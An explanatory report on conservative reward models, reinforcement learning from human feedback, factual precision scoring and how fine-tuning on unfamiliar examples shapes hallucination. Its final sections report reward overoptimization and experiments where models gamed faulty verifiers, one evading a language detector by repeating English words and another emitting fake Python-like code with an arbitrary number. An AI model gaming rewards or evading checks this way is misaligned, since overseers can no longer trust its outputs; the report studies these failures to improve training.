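# Conservative reward models and reinforcement learning for factual long-form answers

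## Reward models, reinforcement learning and factual errors in long answers

A language model asked for the biography of a little-known person will often write a fluent paragraph that is partly false. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from PerplexityAI, an assistant that combines a language model with web search. Its biography of the baseball pitcher Eric Hacker credited him with the International League's Pitcher of the Year award, but according to Wikipedia he had been Pitcher of the Week. Nothing in the wording would alert a reader who didn't already know about Hacker to the mistake.

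Conservative reward models are one proposed remedy for such errors. Developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning, using a second model, the reward model, to score each answer. The language model learns to write answers that score well. But the reward model may have no more information about Eric Hacker than the language model does, and if it tends to score unknown claims highly, training will encourage invention. A conservative reward model is built to avoid such overestimates. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) introduced the name in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, where they call a prompt unfamiliar when it resembles the prompts in the model's later training but requires knowledge the model lacks.

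### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. Most of its information about people and events comes from this stage. A pretrained model can continue a text but doesn't reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives a pretrained Llama model with 405 billion parameters the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, a deadline in an online gambling law and the rights of plant breeders.

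Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) turns a model that continues text into one that answers prompts. The model still predicts the next token, but it now trains on example prompts paired with target responses. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used about 13,000 prompts with responses written by hired labelers. The trained model imitates the tone, format and level of detail of its target responses.

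The reward model comes next. It takes a prompt and a response and predicts a single number, the score. Ouyang and colleagues showed labelers several responses to the same prompt, asked them to rank these, and trained the reward model to agree with the rankings. If $r(x, y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the training treats

$$\sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

as the probability that a labeler prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A lead of one point in score thus means a predicted preference of about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model until the responses that labelers actually preferred get high probabilities.

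Reward models predict human preferences only roughly. The ones that Ouyang and colleagues tested predicted the choices of the labelers they had learned from about 72% of the time, and the choices of new labelers about 70% of the time. Some of the errors reflect disagreement among people, which no model could remove. For factual work, one can train the reward model to predict how many of a response's statements are true, rather than which response people prefer.

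In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the language model under training goes by the name of the policy. It receives a prompt and writes a response, the reward model scores the response, and an algorithm changes the policy's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

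Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, normally the SFT model from which reinforcement learning began. The first term is the expected reward: the average score of the responses that the policy itself writes. The other term is the KL penalty. Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from the reference model's, and it equals the average, over the policy's own responses, of

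$$\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The penalty is zero when the policy and the reference model behave identically, and the coefficient $\beta$ scales it. With $\beta = 0.5$, a response that the policy has made eight times as likely as it was under the reference model loses about one point of reward, so the change is worthwhile only if the reward model scores that response at least about a point above the alternatives.

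*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), an early application of this objective to language models, gives several reasons for penalizing the policy when it moves away from the original model. The penalty keeps the policy's output varied, and in the paper's style tasks it also kept the text coherent and on topic. Most important here, it keeps the policy within the range of text where the reward model's scores are meaningful. A reward model learns from a particular set of responses. As the policy changes, it writes text unlike those responses, and the scores become less trustworthy just as training pushes hardest to raise them. Ziegler and colleagues saw something like this when they trained models to summarize online posts. They kept retraining one policy's reward model on labels for that policy's latest output, but trained another policy's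 reward model only once, on the original model's output. Labelers preferred the first policy 71% of the time, and the policy with the fixed reward model often wrote inaccurate summaries.

The KL penalty offers only weak protection against false claims. If the reference model hasn't learned which award Hacker won, it will give the right award and the wrong one roughly equal probability, so the penalty for writing either will be roughly equal too. The penalty can limit how far a policy exploits the reward model's mistakes, but separating true claims from false ones depends almost entirely on the reward.

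Ouyang and colleagues, and later Kang and colleagues, used proximal policy optimization (PPO). In each round of PPO, the policy writes a batch of responses and the reward model scores them. Another network, the value function, estimates the reward to expect from each token onward. The advantage, $A$, is the outcome minus this estimate. Tokens with a positive advantage should become more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely.

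PPO usually takes several update steps on the same batch, and after the first of them the policy is no longer quite the model that wrote the batch. The algorithm therefore tracks the ratio $\rho$ between a token's probability under the current policy and its probability under the policy that produced it, and maximizes

$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big).$$

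With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the objective gives no incentive to raise the probability of a token with a positive advantage by more than 20% in a round, or to lower the probability of a token with a negative advantage by more than 20%.

Clipping and the KL penalty are easy to confuse because both limit how much the policy changes. Clipping limits the change within one round, measured from the policy at the start of that round. Small changes could still add up over many rounds and take the policy far from where it began, which the KL penalty discourages. Lambert reports that most reinforcement learning from human feedback still uses the penalty in 2026, though developers often switch it off when they train models to reason on problems with checkable answers.

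### Why long answers are hard to supervise

Supervision is fairly simple for a short factual question. The target is the right answer, or "I don't know" if the model lacks the knowledge. A biography is harder to supervise because it can be partly right. In a 2023 study by Min and colleagues, biographies written by ChatGPT contained about 35 separate pieces of information on average, more than four per sentence, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Labeling the whole answer true or false would treat a careful biography with one wrong date the same as a complete fabrication.

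Kang and colleagues point out that a good SFT target has to leave out what the model doesn't know while keeping what it does, and that such targets are expensive to collect. The right target also depends on the model. If a model knows that Hacker was a pitcher but knows nothing of his awards, its ideal target mentions the pitching and skips the awards. The same text would train a larger model that does know the awards to leave them out. Somebody would therefore have to find out what a given model knows about each prompt and write an answer limited to that.

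Reinforcement learning avoids this because nobody has to write the ideal answer. The policy generates its own answers, and the reward only has to rank them sensibly. For example, a biography with the false award should score lower than the same biography without it. If it does, the policy can learn to give as much detail as its knowledge supports.

Reinforcement learning requires scores for a very large number of responses. Human fact-checking cost Min and colleagues about $4 per biography. Ziegler and colleagues trained their policies on two million responses each, which would cost $8 million per run at that rate. Automatic checking is far cheaper, but Kang and colleagues still found it too slow and expensive to use inside the training loop, although faster claim checkers have since made this more practical. They instead had an automatic checker label 10,000 responses and trained a reward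 model on the labels. A reward model can score as many responses as the training needs, but it relies on the knowledge stored in its weights and can't consult a source.

### Atomic claims and factual precision

The automatic checker was FActScore, which Min and colleagues designed to measure the accuracy of long answers. It first splits a response into atomic claims, short statements that each carry one piece of information. Min and colleagues call these "atomic facts", although they are often false. "Hacker was a pitcher who won the Pitcher of the Year award" would become two claims, that Hacker was a pitcher and that Hacker won the award. FActScore then compares each claim with a chosen source, which was English Wikipedia in their experiments, and labels it supported or not supported. *OpenFActScore* (2025) calls these two steps atomic fact generation and atomic fact validation.

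Factual precision is the share of a response's atomic claims that the source supports. Write $\mathcal{A}_y$ for the list of claims in response $y$ and $C$ for the source:

$$f(y) = \frac{\text{number of claims in } \mathcal{A}_y \text{ that } C \text{ supports}}{|\mathcal{A}_y|}.$$

If Wikipedia supports 8 of the 10 claims in a biography, the biography's factual precision is 0.8. A model's FActScore is its average factual precision over the prompts it answers.

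The measure doesn't account for how much an answer tells the reader. Removing the two unsupported claims from that biography raises its precision to 1, and it stays at 1 if six of the supported claims are removed too, leaving only two safe remarks. Refusals are left out of the average, so a model can also keep its score high by declining hard prompts. ChatGPT declined about 14% of the prompts, while the version of InstructGPT in the same test declined almost none. Min and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the refusal rate and the number of claims per answer alongside the score. This is important for any method that trains on factual accuracy, because the easiest way for a model to make fewer errors is to say less.

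The definition also assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that the source doesn't contradict itself, and that every claim weighs the same. The last assumption is the most artificial, since an invented criminal conviction counts no more than a wrong middle name. "Supported" also doesn't mean quite the same as "true". When Min and colleagues searched the whole web for 30 unsupported claims about rarely mentioned people, they found support for 3. Still, biographies checked against Wikipedia fit the assumptions fairly well, and where two human checkers labeled the same text, they agreed on 88% to 96% of claims, depending on the model that wrote it.

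By this measure, with human checkers, InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI 71.5%. Those systems are long out of date, so their scores are a poor guide to current ones. The error patterns are more useful. Errors are more common on subjects a model knows less about, and longer answers leave more room for them. ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% for the people mentioned most often in pretraining text to 16% for the rarest, and for all the systems, claims late in an answer were less accurate than early ones.

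The automatic version of FActScore uses one language model to split the text into claims and another to judge each claim, usually with retrieved Wikipedia passages. The best variants came within two percentage points of the human score for each system, but wrong acceptances and wrong rejections can cancel out in these overall scores. The judges did worse on single claims, and ChatGPT erred mostly by accepting claims it should have rejected.

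In one of these errors, several of the automatic judges accepted the claim that Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, though Wikipedia calls him a Canadian architect. Even a judge that had retrieved passages to read accepted it, which Min and colleagues attribute to a strong association between the name and the nationality. An ordinary reward model has less to go on than that judge, because it relies only on what it learned in training. When it has no information about a person, its score reflects a general tendency picked up from its training data, which may well be to score claims generously.

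How can we stop a reward model from overrating claims it cannot judge? If we can, will a policy trained on its scores write more reliable long answers, or just shorter ones? Kang and colleagues report a higher share of true claims in biographies and plot summaries, with no drop in the number of true claims, but this evidence comes from one set of experiments on one fairly small model.

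## What a model predicts when an input is unfamiliar

A reward model scores every response, even a biography of someone who never came up in its training. Kang and colleagues argue that the score for an unfamiliar input depends on the labels of the training examples that were also unfamiliar to the model. If they are right, developers can set that score by changing how they label those examples.

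### Defining and scoring unfamiliarity

Kang and colleagues call a question unfamiliar when the pretrained model never learned what it needs to answer it, even if the question looks just like the fine-tuning data. Suppose developers fine-tune a model on trivia questions and then ask it who founded an obscure brewery. If the pretrained model never learned the answer, it will probably name some plausible person who had nothing to do with the brewery. The model will probably write nonsense if given a page of chess notation, but Kang and colleagues don't count an odd format as unfamiliarity. To keep odd formats out of their tests, they drew the test questions from the same source as the fine-tuning questions.

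Because models differ in what they know, each one needs its own measurements. To get a query's unfamiliarity score, Kang and colleagues show the pretrained model a few worked examples from the same task, add the query, and measure how badly the model answers. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions with options A to D, the score is the negative log likelihood of the right letter,

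$$u(x) = -\log p(a^{*} \mid x),$$

where $p(a^{*} \mid x)$ is the probability that the pretrained model gives to the right letter $a^{*}$. The score is 0 if the model is certain of the right letter and 1.39 if it spreads its probability evenly over all four. Questions scoring above 0.36 counted as unfamiliar. That cutoff corresponds to a probability of about 70%, so a question could count as unfamiliar even though the model favored the right answer.

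TriviaQA consists of trivia questions with short free-form answers. Each question's score is the number of wrong answers among 12 samples, and a question with more than six wrong answers counts as unfamiliar. For biographies and plot summaries, the score is the average number of false claims in two sampled responses, so it also tends to rise with response length.

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) grades a model's knowledge more finely. The researchers put each question to Google's PaLM 2-S model with ten different sets of worked examples, and recorded its top answer and 16 random samples for each set. They call a fact HighlyKnown if the top answer is right every time, MaybeKnown if it is right only sometimes, WeaklyKnown if only the random samples are ever right, and Unknown if no answer is right. For example, the founder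 of Science of Mind (Ernest Holmes) was HighlyKnown, and the location of Benedict (Hubbard County) was Unknown. About 36% of the questions in their dataset were Unknown.

### Hard cases for the score

All these scores measure failure, which can have causes other than ignorance, such as a widespread misconception. A model that answers "Sydney" whenever someone asks for the capital of Australia scores 12 out of 12. It also scores 12 if it makes twelve different wrong guesses about an obscure village, although it has a strong association in the first case and none in the second. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) also warns that what a pretrained model "knows" may include false beliefs.

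This limits how much the choice of a reward model's default prediction can help. The default is the output the model gives when it has no useful information about the input. If the model firmly associates Sydney with the capital of Australia, it will give a high score to the false claim that Sydney is the capital, whatever its default is.

Facts that a model can guess cause the opposite problem. About 61% of the time, a model that picks at random between two plausible answers will get six or fewer of its 12 samples wrong, and the question will then count as familiar. Some guesses are better than random. A model that assumes everyone with an Italian name is Italian will score well on many people it has never encountered, and will be wrong only about those with another nationality, such as Canadian.

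People who are only partly familiar to the model are harder still, because the score applies to the whole query. A model may have learned that Eric Hacker was a pitcher but nothing about his awards, yet "Write a biography of Eric Hacker" gets a single score. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their account covers entirely unfamiliar examples, while many real queries are partly familiar.

Becker and colleagues get closer to the problem by testing each claim separately. They ask the pretrained model five questions about a claim and sample two answers to each. They count the claim as known if at least two questions get an answer that implies it and no more than two get an answer that contradicts it. By this test, 79% of the factual claims in a set of ordinary fine-tuning responses counted as known for a Qwen model with four billion parameters. The test would distinguish claims about Hacker's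 pitching from claims about his awards, but it still labels every claim as either known or unknown.

A model can also fail to recall a fact it has learned. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested storage and recall separately, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They tested storage by giving a model the original passage up to the point where the answer appears and having it either complete the sentence or answer a question. They tested recall by removing the passage and asking four questions, two of them reversed so that the answer became part of the question. The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% of them when they answered without reasoning first.

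*Beyond Reasoning* (2026) similarly concludes from reinforcement learning that a model's top answer may be wrong only because the right one has a low probability, and that training can raise that probability without adding new knowledge.

This matters more for a model that writes answers than for one that judges them. Calderon and colleagues found that models had more trouble answering reversed questions than direct ones, but could pick the right answer from a list equally well for both. A reward model is given the claim and only has to recognize it, so a score based on failed attempts to write the answer may overstate how much the reward model can't recognize.

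### Reversion to the optimal constant solution

The idea of a default prediction predates this work on language models. Many researchers had assumed that neural networks behave erratically on inputs unlike their training data. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that predictions often drift toward one particular constant as the inputs become stranger. They call it the optimal constant solution, the best prediction available to a network that has to ignore its input:

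$$f^{*}_{\text{constant}} = \arg\min_{f} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(f, y_i).$$

The $y_i$ are the $N$ training labels, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, which measures how bad a prediction is, and $\arg\min$ picks the constant $f$ with the lowest average loss. This constant depends on the loss. A classifier trained with the usual cross-entropy loss falls back on the frequency of each class in the training data. If a tenth of the training images show cats, its default probability for "cat" is 10%. With squared error, the constant is the average label.

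In 2023, Kang and colleagues tested this on eight datasets, including everyday objects, skin lesions, faces and Amazon reviews. Some test inputs were blurred or otherwise corrupted, while others were drawings instead of photographs or came from patients in another country. To measure how much a test set differed from the training data, the researchers trained a small classifier to tell the two apart. The more easily it did so, the closer the main network's predictions generally came to the constant. The evidence on language was thin, because Amazon reviews were the only text and, to make the shift larger, the researchers kept only the test reviews that the network had misclassified.

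Their explanation starts from what happens inside a layer. A layer multiplies the features $\phi(x)$ that it receives by a matrix of weights $W$, adds a bias $b$ and applies a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$:

$$\sigma\big(W\phi(x) + b\big).$$

The bias is the same for every input. Training shapes the weights to respond to the fairly narrow range of feature patterns that training inputs produce. An unfamiliar input's features lie partly outside that range, so $W\phi(x)$ is smaller than usual. The loss of signal compounds from layer to layer until the biases largely determine the output. The researchers calculated what a network would output if a late layer received no signal, and the result was close to the optimal constant.

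They also analyzed a simplified class of deep networks mathematically. Training these networks tends to produce weights that nearly eliminate features outside a single direction. The final bias depends on the labels of the training points that the network classifies with the smallest margin, and it approximates the optimal constant only if those points have the same balance of labels as the full dataset.

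The rule has exceptions. When Kang and colleagues altered images of handwritten digits to fool a classifier, the features grew instead of shrinking, and the predictions moved away from the constant. Speckled noise had the same effect on a network that estimated people's ages from photographs, possibly because the network processed the speckles as wrinkles. The adversarial exception is worrying for reward models because reinforcement learning also searches for outputs that score highly. A policy could find text that gets a high score for reasons unrelated to truth, and a low default would not protect against it.

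The 2023 work also contained a small forerunner of a conservative reward model. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for assigning an image to each of ten classes: 1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. Over the training data, any given class is right a tenth of the time, so its average reward is

$$\frac{1 \times 1 + 9 \times (-4)}{10} = -3.5.$$

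Declining always earns 0. As the images became noisier, the predicted rewards moved toward these averages, and a program that chose the option with the highest predicted reward declined more often. Nobody had trained it on noisy images or told it when to decline.

### The best blind guess after fine-tuning

A fine-tuned language model differs from these networks because it already holds a great deal of knowledge when fine-tuning starts. Kang and colleagues argue that this changes which examples set the default. On familiar examples, the pretrained model already has useful associations between questions and answers, and fine-tuning can build on them. On unfamiliar examples it has few or none. The model can still lower its loss on the unfamiliar group by learning what sort of answer these examples tend to have. The best it can do without using the input is

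$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P}\; \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{i \in U} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i).$$

$U$ is the set of unfamiliar fine-tuning examples, and $P$ is a single prediction that the model gives for all of them. The supervision $s_i$ is a target response in SFT, a label for a reward model, and a reward function in reinforcement learning. The formula is the same as the optimal constant solution, except that it sums over only the unfamiliar examples. Kang and colleagues call the result an intelligent "blind guess" and hypothesize that models learn it during fine-tuning and revert to it whenever a query is unfamiliar.

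Consider a reward model that judges single claims and predicts a probability $q$ that a claim is true. Suppose $n$ of its training claims are unfamiliar and $k$ of those carry the label "true". If it gives the same $q$ to all of them, its cross-entropy loss is

$$-k\log q - (n-k)\log(1-q).$$

This is smallest where $k/q = (n-k)/(1-q)$, which gives $q = k/n$. So if 80% of the unfamiliar training claims were labeled "true", the default is 0.8 for any unfamiliar claim, including both Hacker's invented award and his real one.

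The familiar claims don't affect this number. Suppose they make up 90% of the training data and half of them are true. The average label over the whole dataset is then 0.53, which the older rule would predict as the default instead of 0.8. A developer who checked only the overall balance of labels would see nothing wrong.

The argument depends on two conditions. The model must have some internal signal that separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, or it couldn't apply a different guess to each group. It must also not memorize the unfamiliar examples, because it could then output their labels without guessing. Gekhman and colleagues found that models fit Unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, so the second condition is reasonable for short training runs, but after 50 passes through the data their models had memorized all of it.

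### Experiments with answers

Kang and colleagues tested the hypothesis by changing only the supervision of unfamiliar examples during training. Most of the experiments used Llama 2 7B, a seven-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2023.

For SFT on MMLU, half the training questions were familiar and half were unfamiliar. In one version of the data, the right answers in both halves were spread evenly across the four letters. The other version changed only the unfamiliar half, where the answers were 50% B and 50% C. The models trained on each version both favored the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the predictions of the model trained on the even data moved toward 25% for each letter. The other model's predictions moved toward 50% B and 50% C, including on questions whose right answer was A or D.

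That result favors $P_{\text{unf}}$ over the older rule. Across both halves of the altered data, B and C each make up 37.5% of the answers, and A and D each make up 12.5%. A model that predicted this overall distribution would have assigned A and D a combined probability of 25%.

The TriviaQA experiment compared three sets of target answers:

- the right answer to every question
- the right answer to familiar questions and "I don't know" to unfamiliar ones
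- "I don't know" to the same number of questions as in the previous set, but chosen at random

When trained on right answers to every question, the model gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. When trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, it instead said "I don't know" more often as the test questions became less familiar. When "I don't know" was assigned to training questions at random, the model said it about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar test questions. The difference therefore came from which training questions had that answer, not from how many did.

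Even so, these experiments don't show that language models work like the image classifiers. The classifiers drifted toward their default on distorted images without having seen any in training, whereas the language models had trained on thousands of unfamiliar questions and could have learned a rule for them directly. Kang and colleagues measured the models' answers, but not whether features shrank inside the models. The difference may not matter much to someone training a reward model, since under either mechanism the default depends on the labels of the training examples.

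The same pattern appeared in reinforcement learning, where the reward for declining determined whether models guessed or declined on unfamiliar questions. In the 2025 version of their paper, Kang and colleagues repeated the SFT and reinforcement learning experiments on TriviaQA with Mistral 7B, a model of similar size, and got similar results. They didn't repeat the experiments on MMLU or, more importantly for this report, those with reward models.

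### Experiments with rewards

Kang and colleagues simplified the reward models' task to deciding whether an answer was right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Right answers came from the datasets. For MMLU, the wrong answers were random incorrect letters. For TriviaQA, they were incorrect answers that Llama 2 7B or the older GPT-2 had written.

Half the familiar training examples had right answers and half had wrong ones. The unfamiliar examples all had right answers in one version of the data and all had wrong answers in the other, so the formula gives defaults of 1 and 0 respectively. On familiar questions, the models gave right answers higher scores than wrong ones. As the questions became less familiar, the scores for both right and wrong answers moved toward the default, which was 1 for models trained on the first version and 0 for models trained on the second.

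This is the most direct evidence that training data can determine whether a reward model gives high or low scores to claims it can't assess. It also shows the drawback of a default score near 0, which is that the model rejects unfamiliar claims whether they are true or false.

Kang and colleagues tested only the two extremes, so a default of 0.8 is derived from the formula, not measured. However, the MMLU experiment with B and C suggests that models can also learn a mixed default. The answers were also at most a few words long. In a biography, the reward model may have information about some claims but not others, and a single unfamiliarity score can't distinguish between them.

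### What later work adds

Becker and colleagues provide the closest test on long answers, though they trained models to write and not to judge. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with four billion parameters on three versions of the same responses. The factual claims in these were all known to the pretrained model, half known, or all unknown. The prompts stayed the same, as did the number of training examples that declined to answer. They then asked each model for biographies of 500 people:

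| Known claims in training | Claims with support in Wikipedia | Number of supported claims | People declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51.8% | 2,679 | 214 |
| 50% | 39.5% | 4,268 | 13 |
| 0% | 39.1% | 3,680 | 4 |

The percentages exclude people the model declined to write about. Training only on known claims made the biographies more accurate, which supports Kang and colleagues' account. The similarity between the 50% and 0% rows also supports it. If the default depends on how the unfamiliar examples look rather than how many there are, both versions should teach the model to fill gaps with claims it can't support.

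The model trained only on known claims declined to write about 43% of the people and produced far fewer supported claims in total. The comparison is imperfect because training responses averaged 16.5 claims in the version with only known claims and 12.6 in the version with only unknown ones.

An experiment by Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, suggests a possible mechanism. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a field of study, and taught a small Qwen model about some of them before fine-tuning. When all the fine-tuning questions about one attribute concerned people the model hadn't learned about, its accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half, even for people it had learned about. The model also paid less attention to the person's name when it answered. A model that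 gives the name little weight will give much the same answer whoever the question is about, as it would if it were guessing blindly.

Dang and colleagues tried to test the role of attention by keeping the attention layers' outputs close to their original values during training. This reduced the errors, but attention to names fell further on some test sets, so the mechanism isn't settled. They also found that including a few known facts about the same attribute limited the damage, and that finishing training on known facts helped. The makeup of the data within each attribute mattered more than the overall share of unknown facts. If the same is true of reward models, a single model may have different defaults for different kinds of claim, such as awards and birth dates.

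Training on unfamiliar facts can also make a model lose facts it already knew. Gekhman and colleagues trained a model only on Unknown facts and tested it on facts it had known very well. It got 95.6% of these right when they stopped training at the best point, but only 55.8% after it had memorized the whole training set. The default prediction that Kang and colleagues hypothesize concerns answers to unfamiliar questions, so it doesn't explain this loss.

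*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) attributes this loss to interference between similar names. The researchers taught models the countries of many invented places. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes. Teaching models a million new facts about places with realistic names reduced their accuracy on real places by 39 percentage points. With codes, the drop was between 0 and 4 points at every scale. If the models had merely learned to answer regardless of what they knew, the codes should have reduced accuracy about as much as the realistic names did.

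The two explanations can both be true, since Kaplan and colleagues measured what happens to facts a model knew, while Kang and colleagues looked mainly at facts it didn't. But a reward model trained on many unfamiliar claims may both learn a default prediction for claims it can't judge and get worse at judging the rest. None of these later experiments trained a reward model, so the size of the second effect is unknown.

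### How reward models do on factual errors

The benchmark *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) provides the best broad evidence on actual reward models, with results for more than 100 of them. Its factuality part has 475 prompts from real users, each with one accurate answer and three inaccurate ones. Some of the answers came from models told to make subtle errors, and others from models answering normally. Two language models independently checked every answer, and the benchmark includes only answers on which they agreed. A reward model passes a prompt if it gives the accurate answer the highest score, so random scoring would pass 25% of the time.

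Among the models with the best overall results in 2025, a model with 72 billion parameters had the highest factuality score, 87.2%, which means it still preferred an inaccurate answer on about one prompt in eight. A model with eight billion parameters scored 84.6%, while Google's general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 67.4% as a judge. Training on one of two public collections of human and automated preferences produced better factuality scores, while training on the other produced better safety scores. This difference fits the idea that a reward model's labels shape its errors, but Malik and colleagues didn't sort the prompts by unfamiliarity, so the cause could be something else.

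The benchmark also can't show whether a reward model is conservative, because it checks only how the model ranks four answers to the same prompt. If a reward model has no information about any of the answers and scores each one by averaging the scores of its claims, all four will get the same default score and tie, whether that default is 0.8 or 0.1.

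## Whether overestimated rewards do more harm than underestimated ones

When a reward model has no information about a claim, its score is often wrong. Kang and colleagues hypothesize that scoring such claims too high does more harm than scoring them too low. They support this with an argument and earlier findings from simulated reinforcement learning tasks, but they don't directly compare the two kinds of error in their own experiments.

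### The argument

Suppose a reward model splits an answer into claims and adds up a reward for each one, positive if it rates the claim as true and negative if it rates it as false. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The policy can leave a claim out.
2. Leaving a claim out earns more than making a false claim.
3. When the reward model rates a false claim as true, making the claim earns more than leaving it out. Training therefore makes the policy more likely to write that claim and others like it.
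4. When the reward model rates a true claim as false, the policy learns to leave it out. The answer loses a detail but gains no error.

For long answers, Kang and colleagues used rewards of +2 for a true claim and −3 for a false one. If a claim has probability $p$ of being true, its average value is

$$2p - 3(1-p) = 5p - 3.$$

Leaving the claim out earns 0, so including it pays only if $p$ is above 0.6.

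Suppose a claim about Eric Hacker's awards has a 30% chance of being true, but the reward model estimates 80%. The claim looks worth +1.0 but is really worth −1.5, so the policy learns to include it and on average does 1.5 points worse than if it had left the claim out. If the true chance is 80% and the reward model estimates 30%, the policy leaves the claim out and forgoes 1.0 point on average.

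The scoring thus makes overestimates somewhat more harmful, since an overestimate can lose up to 3 points on a single claim, compared with 2 for an underestimate. This difference depends entirely on the choice of rewards. With +3 and −2, underestimates would do more harm. Many errors also do no harm. If the reward model puts the 30% claim at 50%, for example, the policy still does best to leave it out.

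### Why training finds the overestimates

A stronger reason to worry about overestimates is that training moves the policy toward whichever of its many possible answers score highest, so it doesn't encounter the reward model's errors at random.

Suppose the policy could add any of 100 details to Hacker's biography, each with a 30% chance of being true and so worth −1.5. If the reward model's errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, the largest of the 100 errors will be about 2.5 on average, so the best-looking detail will seem to be worth about +1.0. Although the reward model has no overall bias, the policy learns to include a detail worth −1.5 when leaving it out would earn 0. Underrating one of the other 99 details does no harm, because the policy should leave that detail out anyway.

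Training doesn't correct an overestimated reward either, because a fixed reward model gives the overrated claim the same high score every time. If the rewards came from a fact-checker, the claim would score poorly and the policy would learn to stop making it.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as a policy pursues a flawed reward, though they looked at the general quality of answers and not at facts. Human judgments would have cost too much, so a reward model with six billion parameters served as the "gold" judge. Gao and colleagues used it to label 100,000 comparisons, and trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on 90% of them. They then trained policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score. It rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. The curve for reinforcement learning fitted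 the formula

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}})}.$$

$R$ is the gain in gold score, $d$ measures how far the policy has moved from the initial policy $\pi_{\text{init}}$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy's size and training data. The gain peaks where the derivative is zero, at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. At about 2.7 times that distance, the predicted gain has fallen back to zero.

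*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimization as this declining stretch, where true reward falls as proxy reward rises. Larger proxies and more training data reduced the problem. A KL penalty acted like early stopping. It kept the policy from going as far along the curve but didn't raise the curve, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which used GPT-4's preferences in place of a gold score, found that the formula also fits methods that train no separate reward model.

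Gao and colleagues discuss random noise as one cause. If the proxy score is the true reward $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed with an average of zero, then a response with proxy score $s$ has an expected true reward of

$$s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

If the noise and the true reward have equal variance, half of any apparent gain is real. Such noise leaves the true reward lower than the proxy score suggests, but can't make it fall, since a higher proxy score still means a higher true reward on average. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to the policy moving toward text unlike anything in the proxy's training data.

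The formula also assumes that the noise is the same for every option, which isn't true for factual claims. Leaving a claim out scores 0 with no error, while the score for an unfamiliar claim can be far off. Noise alone can then cause substantial harm, as it did with the 100 details.

### Experiments with deliberate errors

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) come closest to a controlled test of the asymmetry in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two small language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using a program called a verifier to mark answers right or wrong. They then built specific errors into the verifier.

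When the verifier rejected right answers that used a common piece of mathematical formatting, the models dropped the formatting and eventually did about as well as with a correct verifier. Even rejecting every answer in English only delayed them. One model switched to Chinese, and the other evaded the language detector by repeating English words.

Wrongly accepting answers did more damage than wrongly rejecting them. In one experiment the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", and in another it accepted any answer containing "python". In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for a correct verifier. The model trained with the "python" verifier had learned to write something resembling Python code, followed by an arbitrary number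 as its supposed output.

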